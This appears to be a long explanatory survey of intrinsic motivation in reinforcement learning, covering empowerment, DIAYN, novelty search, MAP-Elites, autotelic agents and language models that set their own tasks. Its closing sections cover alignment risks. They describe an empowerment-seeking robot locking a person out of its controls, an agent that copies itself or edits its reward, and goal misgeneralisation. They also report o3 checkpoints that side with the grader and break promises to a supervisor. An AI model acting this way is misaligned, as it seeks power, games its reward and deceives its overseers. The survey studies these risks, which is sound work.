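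An agent can use empowerment to reshape its surroundings. Salge and colleagues put agents in a simulated world of blocks and gave them no task. The agents dealt with hazards and altered the blocks so that they could reach more places. Agents with different bodies produced noticeably different structures.

### Guessing the action

One way to estimate empowerment is to train a second model to guess which action the agent took from the states before and after it. The agent's reward is

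r = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)

where π is the probability that the agent's policy gave to the action and q is the probability that the guesser gives it after seeing the result. At the centre of the grid, an agent moving at random picks each move with probability 1/4. The guesser is always right, so the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. In the corner, a successful move also earns 2 bits. After a blocked move, the guesser can't tell which wall the robot walked into, so the reward is log₂ ½ − log₂ ¼ = 1 bit. The average is 1.5 bits, slightly below the true empowerment of 1.58. On average this estimate can never be too high. It is exact when the guesser is as good as possible and the agent chooses its actions in the way that achieves the maximum.

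Belikov prefers guessing the action to predicting the next state because there are usually far fewer possible actions than possible states. When actions are continuous, as with a robot arm that can turn by any amount, an agent may have infinite empowerment in a world without noise, and it can increase its empowerment just by making bigger movements. Designers can prevent this by limiting the range of movement and adding noise to what the agent observes.

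### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, applied a similar guessing game to whole behaviours. Their method, DIAYN, works as follows:

1. At the start of each attempt, the program picks a skill number at random, say from 1 to 8.
2. The policy receives this number and acts on it until the attempt ends.
3. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state and guesses the number.
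4. The policy earns more reward the more confident the discriminator is in the right number, and the discriminator learns from its mistakes.

If z is the skill, the reward is log q(z | s) − log p(z). With eight equally likely skills and logarithms to base 2, the reward is 3 bits when the discriminator assigns probability 1 to the right skill and zero when it assigns all eight the same probability. The discriminator receives states but not actions, so gripping a cup harder doesn't count as a new skill unless the cup moves. The policy also earns a bonus for acting as randomly as possible. This spreads the skills out, because the discriminator can only distinguish skills with random variation if they stay well apart.

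| | Empowerment | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|
| What the second model guesses | The action, from the states before and after | The skill, from a single state |
| How long each choice lasts | One step, or a fixed number of steps | The whole attempt |
| What the reward favours | Places with many predictable options | Behaviours that lead to different places |

Eysenbach and colleagues point out that DIAYN can be seen as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are whole skills. Such an agent resembles the upper level in hierarchical reinforcement learning, except that it has no assigned task.

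Without any task reward, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. A simulated ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curved path, but never in a straight line. On two classic control problems, balancing a pole and driving an underpowered car up a hill, some of the learned skills solved the task.

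People still had to decide which skills were useful. The researchers used the task reward to pick the best skill for a benchmark and to train an upper level that combined skills. With this training, the cheetah jumped hurdles and the ant visited five points in a set order, and both did better than agents without a hierarchy, including one with a curiosity bonus. The ant did better still when the researchers specified what kind of skill to look for by showing the discriminator only the position of the ant's body. The system could copy an expert's flip but not an expert's handstand.

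### Agents that stop exploring

An agent can gain a lot of empowerment while staying in one place. Suppose the grid contains a dial with 64 settings, and the robot can select any of them in one action. The dial gives it log₂ 64 = 6 bits, while the open floor gives 2, so it will stay at the dial. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it to people getting hooked on computer games. A robot with a notebook can earn reward by filling it with random symbols. If one agent answers every message predictably, another gains 10 bits per message by choosing at random from a vocabulary of 1,024 words, although neither achieves anything.

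Belikov suggests making energy scarce, the same remedy as for curious agents that keep throwing a die. Scarcity could work on an empowerment-seeking agent without any reward for food. If hunger makes the agent's movements weaker and less reliable, its actions predict less of what happens next, so eating increases its empowerment. Competition from other agents might also force the agent to leave its toy, unless they divide up the territory and each keep a toy. Belikov proposes these ideas as experiments and reports no results.

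DIAYN has a similar problem. An agent that starts in the middle of a round room could learn eight skills by taking one small step in each of eight directions. The discriminator could identify every skill from its direction, so the agent would earn nearly full reward without seeing the rest of the room. Adding more skills would only make the angles between them smaller. The bonus for random movement discourages this, because random steps near the centre often move the agent into directions that belong to other skills, but the effect depends on the weight the designer gives the bonus. *Balancing State Exploration and Skill Diversity in Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) reports that newer methods still struggled to balance exploration with skill diversity. Its method adds a separate reward for reaching distant states and adjusts the weights of the two rewards during training.

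DIAYN also discourages two skills from ending in the same place, even when that would be useful. A robot might get a spoon into a mug by picking up the spoon or by scooping it up with the mug. The final states look alike, so the discriminator can't distinguish the two methods, and the reward falls.

### A reward for power

An agent rewarded for control over its surroundings is rewarded for gaining power, which could bring it into conflict with people. Suppose the slippery floor is now dry, but a person takes over the robot's controls half the time and picks moves the robot can't predict. The robot's empowerment is again 0.45 bits, and it could restore this to 2 bits by locking the person out.

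Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, stress that an empowerment-seeking agent wants power for its own sake, not only as a means to some other reward. If two regions offer the same reward, an ordinary agent may be indifferent between them, while an empowerment-seeking agent will choose the one where it has more control. They also argue, less convincingly, that AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, ends up maximising empowerment. In their equations, learning brings the agent's policy closer to the ideal one, which makes an estimate of empowerment more accurate, but a more accurate estimate doesn't give the agent more control.

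The danger depends on how far ahead the agent looks and how much it observes. A robot that counts the squares it can reach in three moves has no use for money or political influence, but it would if it counted everything it could bring about over ten years. Designers can limit the danger by restricting how far ahead the agent looks or what it observes, but this also makes the agent less capable of the open-ended learning that empowerment was supposed to encourage.

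### Rewarding a person's empowerment instead

The usual reply is that the machine should maximise a person's empowerment instead of its own. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an online essay, argues that a safe AI would not need a detailed model of human values, because people with more options can pursue whatever they value. Designers would then not have to write down an objective or infer one from behaviour.

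*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea in a grid where four heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know where the person wants to go.

| How the assistant works | Person reaches the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
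| Infers the goal from every possible square | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred goals failed when they put a block on the goal, because the person then waited beside the block and gave no further clues. Assistants that maximised empowerment avoided this failure but were slower, so inferring the goal is better when the list of candidate goals is short and correct.

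In a second test, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with an automated copilot. They succeeded 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that was also rewarded for a rough substitute for empowerment, the spread of the craft's final positions across ten random simulations. But when Du and colleagues gave this reward too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft that has landed can reach fewer positions.

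A longer horizon might solve this problem, because a hovering craft eventually runs out of fuel, but it would make others worse. An assistant that counts a person's options decades ahead would object to spending savings on a holiday. People often want to use up their options, for example by marrying or giving money away.

Empowerment also treats all distinguishable outcomes alike. Choosing between 64 kinds of toothpaste can provide up to 6 bits of empowerment, while choosing whether to have a child can provide at most 1. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that over a long enough horizon, maximising a version of a person's empowerment guarantees them a minimum average reward. However, the proof assumes that the person can eventually reach any state and that their rewards are spread uniformly over all possible states. Real preferences are far from uniform; for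 example, almost everyone wants to avoid a house fire.

That version, called effective empowerment, is easier to estimate because it uses the person's actual behaviour instead of the maximum over all possible behaviours. But someone who always walks to work the same way has zero effective empowerment on the journey, even if every road is open. An assistant could therefore raise the score by making the person less predictable, without giving them any new options.

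In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. They cut existing programs at random points and used a model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of each was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest stretch whose total probability stayed above a threshold, then stop. At the 1/16 threshold used in their user study, the assistant would write 26 tokens if each were 90% predictable, but only three if each were 50% predictable. It therefore fills in the obvious parts and leaves the decisions to the programmer.

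Of 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained one limited to 20 tokens. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. Some of this advantage may come from having any training, although the assistant also beat trained alternatives in simulations. The study hardly tests the safety proposal, however, because an autocomplete tool that ends its suggestions at the right point is very different from a machine that plans to increase someone's power. Ellis and colleagues also warn that training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeking agent.

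Empowering one person can also disempower another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that moves boxes for a user in a small grid that also contains a bystander. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with this assistant than with one that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
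|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant stopped on the bystander's goal. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did nothing for the user. Other objectives can cause the same problem. When the assistant could freeze people, rewarding it for the user's goal was much worse for the bystander than rewarding it for the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-based assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference.

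They also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a reward based on the combined power of many people, with assumptions about how rational they are and how they expect one another to behave. Somebody still has to decide how to combine people's power, including whether a large gain for one person can make up for small losses to a thousand others.

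## Agents that set their own goals

A learner rewarded only for reaching a distant goal gets no guidance along the way. Rewarding progress towards the goal provides some, but can lead the learner away from it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push your fingers further in, which would count as a setback on any simple measure of progress. They call such objectives deceptive, and argue that deception becomes more likely as objectives become more ambitious, because it is harder to know in advance which intermediate steps to reward.

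### Searching for novelty instead of the exit

Lehman and Stanley tested this with simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had six sensors for nearby walls, four that showed the direction of the exit, and a small neural network to steer it. An evolutionary program tested the networks, copied the ones with the best scores, made random changes to the copies and repeated the process. One version of the program scored a robot by how close to the exit it finished. The other ignored the exit and scored the robot by how far it finished from where other robots had:

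ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over the k nearest neighbours

Here x is the robot's finishing point, and μᵢ is the i-th closest finishing point among the current robots and an archive of earlier, unusual ones. In the maze, "dist" is the squared distance. If k is 2 and the two nearest robots stopped 1 and 3 metres away, the score is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end, 0.1 metres from each of its two nearest neighbours, scores 0.01.

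| What the score measured | Easier maze: runs that found the exit | Harder maze: runs that found the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40, after 56,334 tests on average | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40, after 18,274 tests on average | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the harder maze, robots that were scored on their closeness to the exit clustered in dead ends near it, because the correct route first led away from the exit. They did no better than robots given random scores.

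The second experiment used a simulated two-legged robot. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for a search that rewarded distance. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from the distance search walked 6.8 metres. A robot that discovers a stepping rhythm may at first fall sooner than one that lunges forward. Novelty search can keep and build on this rhythm, which a search for distance discards.

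Scoring the robots on the remaining distance along the corridors, rather than on closeness to the exit, would have led them straight out. But to calculate that distance, the designer would have to know the route already.

Novelty search also relies on the designer's knowledge, because someone has to decide which differences count. Finishing position was a good choice for a maze. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs, because robots in quite different places could be equally far from the exit. The program was also still maximising a fixed quantity that people had chosen. That quantity no longer included the exit, though the program still checked for the exit to know when to stop.

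Another experiment used Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they like. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper, describes how Kenneth Stanley and Brian Woolley took pictures that users had bred and made them the targets of an automatic search. The search failed to produce pictures as sophisticated. This supports the claim that aiming directly at a result can be a poor way to reach it. But Stanley and Woolley chose the targets after users had found them. A person who had wanted one of those pictures from the start might not have got it by browsing Picbreeder either.

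### Too many new things to try

Novelty search can also fail. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the harder maze, novelty search found the exit in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could earn a high score by wandering into the empty space outside and stopping somewhere new, without learning anything about corridors. Search that rewarded closeness to the exit did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100 runs.

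Mouret and Clune (2015) observe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that novelty search works poorly when the range of possible behaviours is very large. The number of possible behaviours may matter less than how easy it is to produce pointless novelty. In the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley allowed vastly more behaviours by recording each robot's position at 200 moments instead of one, but the search worked about as well as before. The walls still limited where a robot could go, and the program tried simple networks before complicated ones.

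Later methods combine novelty with performance. When creatures evolve in simulation, evolution often settles on whichever body is easiest to exploit. Lehman and Stanley address this problem in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*. Local competition compares a creature only with others like it, so a slow but unusual body can survive while it improves.

Mouret and Clune's method, MAP-Elites, does this with a grid. To design robots, it works as follows:

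1. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as speed, and a few features of interest, such as height and weight. Each combination of height and weight is a cell in the grid.
2. The program generates some random designs and keeps the fastest one in each cell.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a slightly altered copy of the design there.
4. It tests the copy and places it in the cell for its own height and weight, if that cell is empty or the copy is faster than the design already there.
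5. It repeats the last two steps until time runs out.

The method keeps a slow, heavy robot as long as no other robot of its size is faster, and an altered copy of it may turn out to be the fastest light robot. A design can thus become a stepping stone to a goal that nobody was pursuing when the design appeared. Mouret and Clune report that the method's best design is often better than the one found by searching for speed alone, though they call their data preliminary.

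The grid becomes unwieldy as the number of features grows. With ten divisions per feature, two features give 100 cells and eight give 100 million. In *Dominated Novelty Search*, Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025) write that a grid also works badly when the achievable combinations have gaps, a complicated shape or no upper bound, and propose a different rule for local competition.

### What an autotelic agent does

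The maze search produces a robot that can reach one exit. An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end") generates its own goals and learns to reach them, so it builds up a collection of skills. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a pair:

g = (z, R)

where z is a compact description of the goal and R is a function that measures whether, or how nearly, the agent has reached it. The description might be a sentence such as "put the cup in the drawer", a set of coordinates or a picture. The test might be a program that checks whether the cup's position lies inside the drawer. An ordinary reinforcement learner receives rewards but has no access to the rule behind them. An autotelic agent needs the rule itself, so that it can mark its own attempts.

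The agent learns by repeating a loop:

1. **Generate.** It produces possible goals, perhaps by sampling from things it has seen happen. An agent called IMAGINE recombines the sentences it knows, so that from "push the red cup" and "lift the blue ball" it could form "lift the red cup".
2. **Choose.** It picks one goal to practise.
3. **Act.** A single policy takes in both the present situation and the description of the goal, and selects actions.
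4. **Test.** The agent applies the goal's test to what happened and gives itself a reward.
5. **Relabel.** It looks for other goals that the same attempt would have achieved.
6. **Learn.** It updates its policy from the original and relabelled attempts. More advanced agents also update their descriptions, their tests and their way of choosing goals.

Relabelling can make a failed attempt useful. Suppose a robot tries to push a cup to a chosen square on a table with 100 squares, and at first the cup ends up on a random square. The robot will succeed about once in a hundred attempts. But every attempt succeeds at moving the cup to the square where it stopped, so relabelling gives the robot a hundred successes to learn from. (HIRO's relabelling has a different purpose, which is to keep old records up to date.)

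Relabelling doesn't help with squares the cup has never reached. It can also count luck as skill. If a robot tries to roll a six and gets a two, relabelling records the roll as a success at rolling twos, although the same roll could have produced any number.

In their survey, Colas and colleagues call any agent that selects its own goals "autotelic", even if people wrote the list of goals and all the tests. They even apply the term to Agent57, an Atari-playing program that chooses at the start of each game how much weight to give curiosity and how much to give the score. Agent57's makers never described this choice as setting a goal, but Colas and colleagues do, because they count the part of the program that makes the choice as part of the agent. An agent's independence therefore can't be judged from the label, and it is more informative to ask who supplied each part.

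| Kind of agent | Who proposes the goals | Who supplies the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic | People | People |
| Autotelic | The agent | People in simple versions, the agent in advanced ones |
| Autotelic and teachable | The agent and people | The agent and people |

Olivier Sigaud, Colas and others proposed the last kind in 2021. Colas and colleagues complain that deep reinforcement learning rarely includes social interaction, and that when it does, the interaction is usually direct instruction that leaves the agent no autonomy. A child, by contrast, can invent a game with blocks and also learn one from a friend. The researchers hope that agents that learn among people will acquire goals that make sense to people.

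### Choosing what to practise

An agent with many possible goals will waste most of its time if it picks them at random. A common solution is to favour goals on which its success rate is changing. This applies the idea of learning progress to skills instead of predictions. For example, a robot with three goals might pick one at random 30% of the time and otherwise pick in proportion to its recent progress on each.

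| Goal | Success rate last week | Success rate now | Change | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 98% | 98% | 0 | 10% |
| Lift a wardrobe | 0% | 0% | 0 | 10% |
| Stack two blocks | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 80% |

Most agents of this kind respond to a fall in the success rate as well as a rise. If the robot's success at picking up blocks dropped to 78%, that would also be a change of 20 points, so the robot would return to the skill it was forgetting and divide 90% of its practice equally between the two block tasks.

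A simpler rule is to practise goals of medium difficulty, but like a reward for surprise, this can trap an agent in games of chance. An agent that calls coin tosses will always be right about half the time, so the goal will always count as medium difficulty. Choosing goals by learning progress avoids this trap, but a goal that is too hard for now shows no more progress than an impossible one. The random 30% gives the robot a chance to notice when such a goal comes within reach.

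Measuring progress takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of goals. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model (248 million parameters) in a text world where an agent can pick up objects and grow plants and animals. Each goal combined an instruction with a scene, and 80% were impossible. For example, the agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because it needs water to grow plants. Only 0.1% of the goals involved growing carnivores, the hardest task.

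With 25,000 goals and 500,000 attempts, an agent that chose at random would try each goal about 20 times. MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's success at any goal from the goal's wording, and compares its current predictions with earlier ones. Because the model represents similar goals similarly, practice at growing one plant also updates its predictions for other plants.

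MAGELLAN was the only method that reached a 90% success rate in every category without relying on experts to group the goals. On goals it had never practised, its predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. A version with expert groups learned faster than MAGELLAN. When that version explored at random, it chose among five groups, only one of which contained the impossible goals, whereas about 80% of MAGELLAN's random choices were impossible goals.

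MAGELLAN learned which goals to practise, but it didn't invent any. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from their small, controlled environment to open-ended learning in the real world.

### Language models that propose their own tasks

A language model can write a new goal as easily as any other sentence. Voyager, an early example from 2023, was a *Minecraft* agent that used GPT-4 to propose its next task based on its possessions and surroundings, write a program to carry out the task, and judge whether it had worked. People supplied the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible.

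Unlike Voyager, which did not retrain its language model, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model both to set coding problems and to solve them. Each problem is based on a program, an input and an output. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, the input might be 3 and the output 7. The solver may have to work out the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits the examples. The system runs the code in Python to reject broken problems and check answers without human help.

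The model earns reward for each correct answer. It also earns reward for setting a problem, which depends on its average success rate r over several attempts at solving it. The reward is 1 − r, except that it is zero if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. With eight attempts, the rewards would be:

| Correct attempts out of eight | Reward for setting the problem |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 |
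| 4 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 |

The formula gives the most reward for problems that the model can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. It also counts a lucky guess the same as a real solution. If a program scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess which of eight numbers will come out, the average reward would be about 0.53. That is slightly more than for a problem that the model can solve half the time, although the solver would learn nothing useful from guessing. Rewarding measured progress would avoid this, but it would require training the model on each problem and testing it again.

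The method improved models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by an average of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points across coding and mathematics tests. One 7-billion-parameter model gained 15.2 points in mathematics after practising only coding problems it had set itself. On average, the trained models scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models that had learned from problems chosen by people.

The "zero" in the title refers to the training problems. The models had already learned from a great deal of human writing, and people chose the programming language, the three kinds of problem and both rewards. Each model could decide which program to ask about but couldn't study anything other than programs.

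In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (October 2025), Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool gave a model much more freedom and no extra training. Their agent, built from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, could list, read and write files in the folder that contained its own program. In each run, it read any message from the user, set itself a task, wrote and ran code to complete it, and saved a summary. Only what it had written to files carried over to the next run. The researchers instructed it to be curious and explore its surroundings.

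The agent was good at following detailed instructions. When Nachkov and colleagues asked which file held the agent's prompt template, it found the main program and traced the file from there. But it answered questions about the program correctly only when they referred to the agent in the third person. When a question used "you" instead, the agent didn't connect the code with itself.

When nobody gave the model a task, it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs to check for perfect and square numbers. It did these tasks very well, but they are standard exercises for beginning programmers and probably appeared many times in its training data.

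Poor record-keeping caused some of the repetition. The agent sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result without the task, and then set itself the same task again. It produced the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to save each task together with its actions and the outcome. It also responded sensibly when a user asked for something more novel, but it didn't save the request, so the effect was soon lost. It looked at its files only when encouraged to explore, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones.

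Nachkov and colleagues think the main reason is that nobody had trained the model to propose tasks. *Absolute Zero* suggests that such training can help, at least where a computer can check the answers. Nachkov and colleagues observed only one small model and didn't count how often each behaviour occurred, so their evidence can't show whether a larger model would choose better.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) examined much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Each model ran in continuous cycles with a lasting memory, a private note from its previous cycle and a way to message the operator. The study reports spontaneous "meta-cognitive" patterns, in which the models thought about their own thinking. The set-up may have encouraged this. Each model had no user and no task, so much of what it read in each cycle was its own earlier thoughts. The instructions also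 described it as an agent "designed for continuous exploration", so its exploration wasn't entirely spontaneous. The researchers set the randomness of most of the models' outputs very low, which favours each model's most likely responses over more unusual ones.

By 2026, developers were giving this kind of freedom to agents that do practical work. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began automatically after the user had been away for 30 minutes. The agent chose its own tasks from built-in routines for patrolling the computer and improving itself. A fixed policy allowed it to inspect files, write reports, build tools and do reversible maintenance, but not to publish, make payments or make destructive changes to the system. This single demonstration by its developers doesn't establish how well such agents choose tasks in general. The poor tests that models designed for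 METR suggest that proposing worthwhile tasks is still hard even for models that can solve very difficult ones.

### What counts as success

Success rate isn't enough to judge an agent that chooses its own goals, because the agent could succeed every time by choosing to write the same prime-number checker over and over. Colas and colleagues list several other measures, but each depends on somebody's view of what the agent should be able to do.

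| Measure | Example | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | How much of a maze the agent visits | Which places or events count |
| Generalisation | Success at goals kept out of its training | Which goals to keep out |
| Transfer | How fast it learns a later task | The later task |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with distractions and impossible goals | Which difficulties to include |
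| Internal inspection | Whether it generates goals beyond its past experience | What a good set of goals looks like |

Transfer allows the clearest comparison, because researchers can test the agent against one trained for the later task from the start. *Absolute Zero* made a similar comparison between its models and others on standard tests. But Colas and colleagues warn that performance on later tasks is only a proxy for what the agent has learned. If designers chose agents for their scores on a particular test, that test would become the new external objective.

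Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, try to define the basic property that many of these researchers seek. They call a process open-ended if it keeps producing, from time to time and without end, things that an observer considers novel. No finite experiment can prove that a process has this property, and whether it does depends on the observer. For example, a second prime-number checker was new to Nachkov's agent if it had forgotten the first, even though a person reading the log would recognize a repeat.

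Novelty alone doesn't make a result worthwhile. Lehman and Stanley point out that their maze search could continue forever after finding the exit, producing robots that each stop in a slightly different place. All would be new, but very few people would find them interesting. Colas and colleagues therefore expect that people will have to judge agents that set their own goals partly by working with them, setting them challenges and seeing what they have become good at.

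## Do learned goals solve the alignment problem or move it?

Colas and colleagues hope for goals that make sense to people. Such goals would make agents easier to understand but not necessarily safe. The alignment problem is how to build machines that try to do what people want. Learned goals would solve it only if the reward behind them covered what people care about, the machine learned the goal its designers had in mind, people could correct the machine as its goals changed, and the goals it settled on included human welfare.

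### Someone still writes the reward

A robot trained to be curious has no written task, but an engineer still wrote its reward formula, which leaves things out just as a sales target does.

Suppose the robot can gain 1 bit by finding out whether a vase is hollow. It can ask the owner, who answers after ten steps, or drop the vase, which takes one step. With γ at 0.9, the bit adds about 0.39 to the return if the robot asks and 1 if it drops the vase, so it drops it. The engineer could penalize breakages, but would then have to think of everything else in the house that matters, which is the original problem of writing an objective.

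A curious robot stops getting reward from things once they are familiar, so it has no reason to fill the Earth with copies of one thing, as a paperclip maximiser would. But there may always be something else to learn, so it could still fill the Earth with laboratories.

If an agent writes its own goals, the engineer still chooses how to judge them. The model in *Absolute Zero* set its own coding problems, but a fixed formula rewarded it most for problems it could only just solve. Engineers could let an agent rewrite that formula too, but the agent would then need a standard for judging the new version, which would come either from the engineers or from whatever training happened to produce.

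### Running past the coin

Even a correct reward can produce the wrong goal. The best-known demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, and rewarded it for collecting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end.

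"Get the coin" and "run to the right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour either goal. The agent still jumped over obstacles as well as before, but it ran to the wrong place. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a trained agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, even though its training reward was correct. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

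The usual remedy is to train on cases where the two goals differ, such as levels with the coin in the middle, but the designer has to notice the difference first. Agents that learn their own tests for success have the same problem. If a robot learned what "cup in the drawer" means from pictures in which the drawer was always shut, it might shut an empty drawer and reward itself.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) why this matters more for agents that plan. Such an agent judges a plan by a learned estimate of the reward and receives the real reward only after it acts. Training makes the estimate accurate in familiar situations, but an inventive plan leads to unfamiliar ones. The reward corrects the estimate after an ordinary mistake, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already copied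 itself to another computer or edited its own reward function.

Byrnes's clearest examples come from people. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug that would strongly activate the brain's reward system, because they don't want to become addicted. Some alcoholics change what their brains reward to match what they want by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. Most of us approve of this, but if a programmer had written the original reward, it would no longer control the agent.

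Alignment researchers often compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who left descendants but produced people who use contraception. This is good evidence that selecting for one thing can produce an intelligent agent that wants another. It is weaker evidence about how large the difference will be in AI, because developers can test a model during training, notice a wrong goal and train it again, which evolution could not do. Developers lose that advantage if a model with a wrong goal behaves well whenever they test it.

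### Pleasing the grader

A language model in training can learn either of two goals, much like the coin and the right-hand end. It can learn to do what users and developers want, or to get high scores from the grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers. Both goals lead to the same behaviour when the grader rewards the right thing. The usual remedy, moving the coin so that the two goals lead to different behaviour, has no equivalent here. Because the grader sets the reward, developers can't create a training case in which getting a high score earns less reward than doing something else.

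Højmark's team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, got around this by changing what models believed about the grader. The method has five steps:

1. Describe a fictional world in which, for example, the grader prefers one way of building lists in Python and users prefer another.
2. Have a language model turn this description into thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos.
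3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences.
5. Compare how often each copy uses the first way of building lists.

If 80% of the first copy's programs use it and 30% of the second's do, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always followed users' preferences would have a negative gap. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt, because the model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. They also had to give users the opposite preference, since a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume users shared it.

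The first test of the method used three versions of an open-weight model, each trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. That version had learned its role least reliably, so the method may not have been at fault.

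The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning to improve its abilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU law. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, which suggests that the later versions weren't simply better at learning what the documents said. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

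Another test was about honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it.

| What the documents said | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task; OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty; OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

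The late version was far more sensitive to the grader's supposed preference. It broke its promise almost as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour, but the belief that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest. This sensitivity is reassuring if graders always reward honesty, but it suggests that the model's honesty could depend on what it thinks someone is checking. The late version showed a similar pattern when choosing whether to falsify a regulatory report.

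These figures come from versions of o3 without safety training, so they don't describe the o3 that the public used. They also don't show why a model sides with the grader. It may seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal from further training. Other models show signs of similar behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

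### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Training can spread a trait that its reward ignores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z measures the trait in each answer, w is how strongly training favours that answer, a bar stands for an average and Δ for a change. "Cov" is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait also tend to do better.

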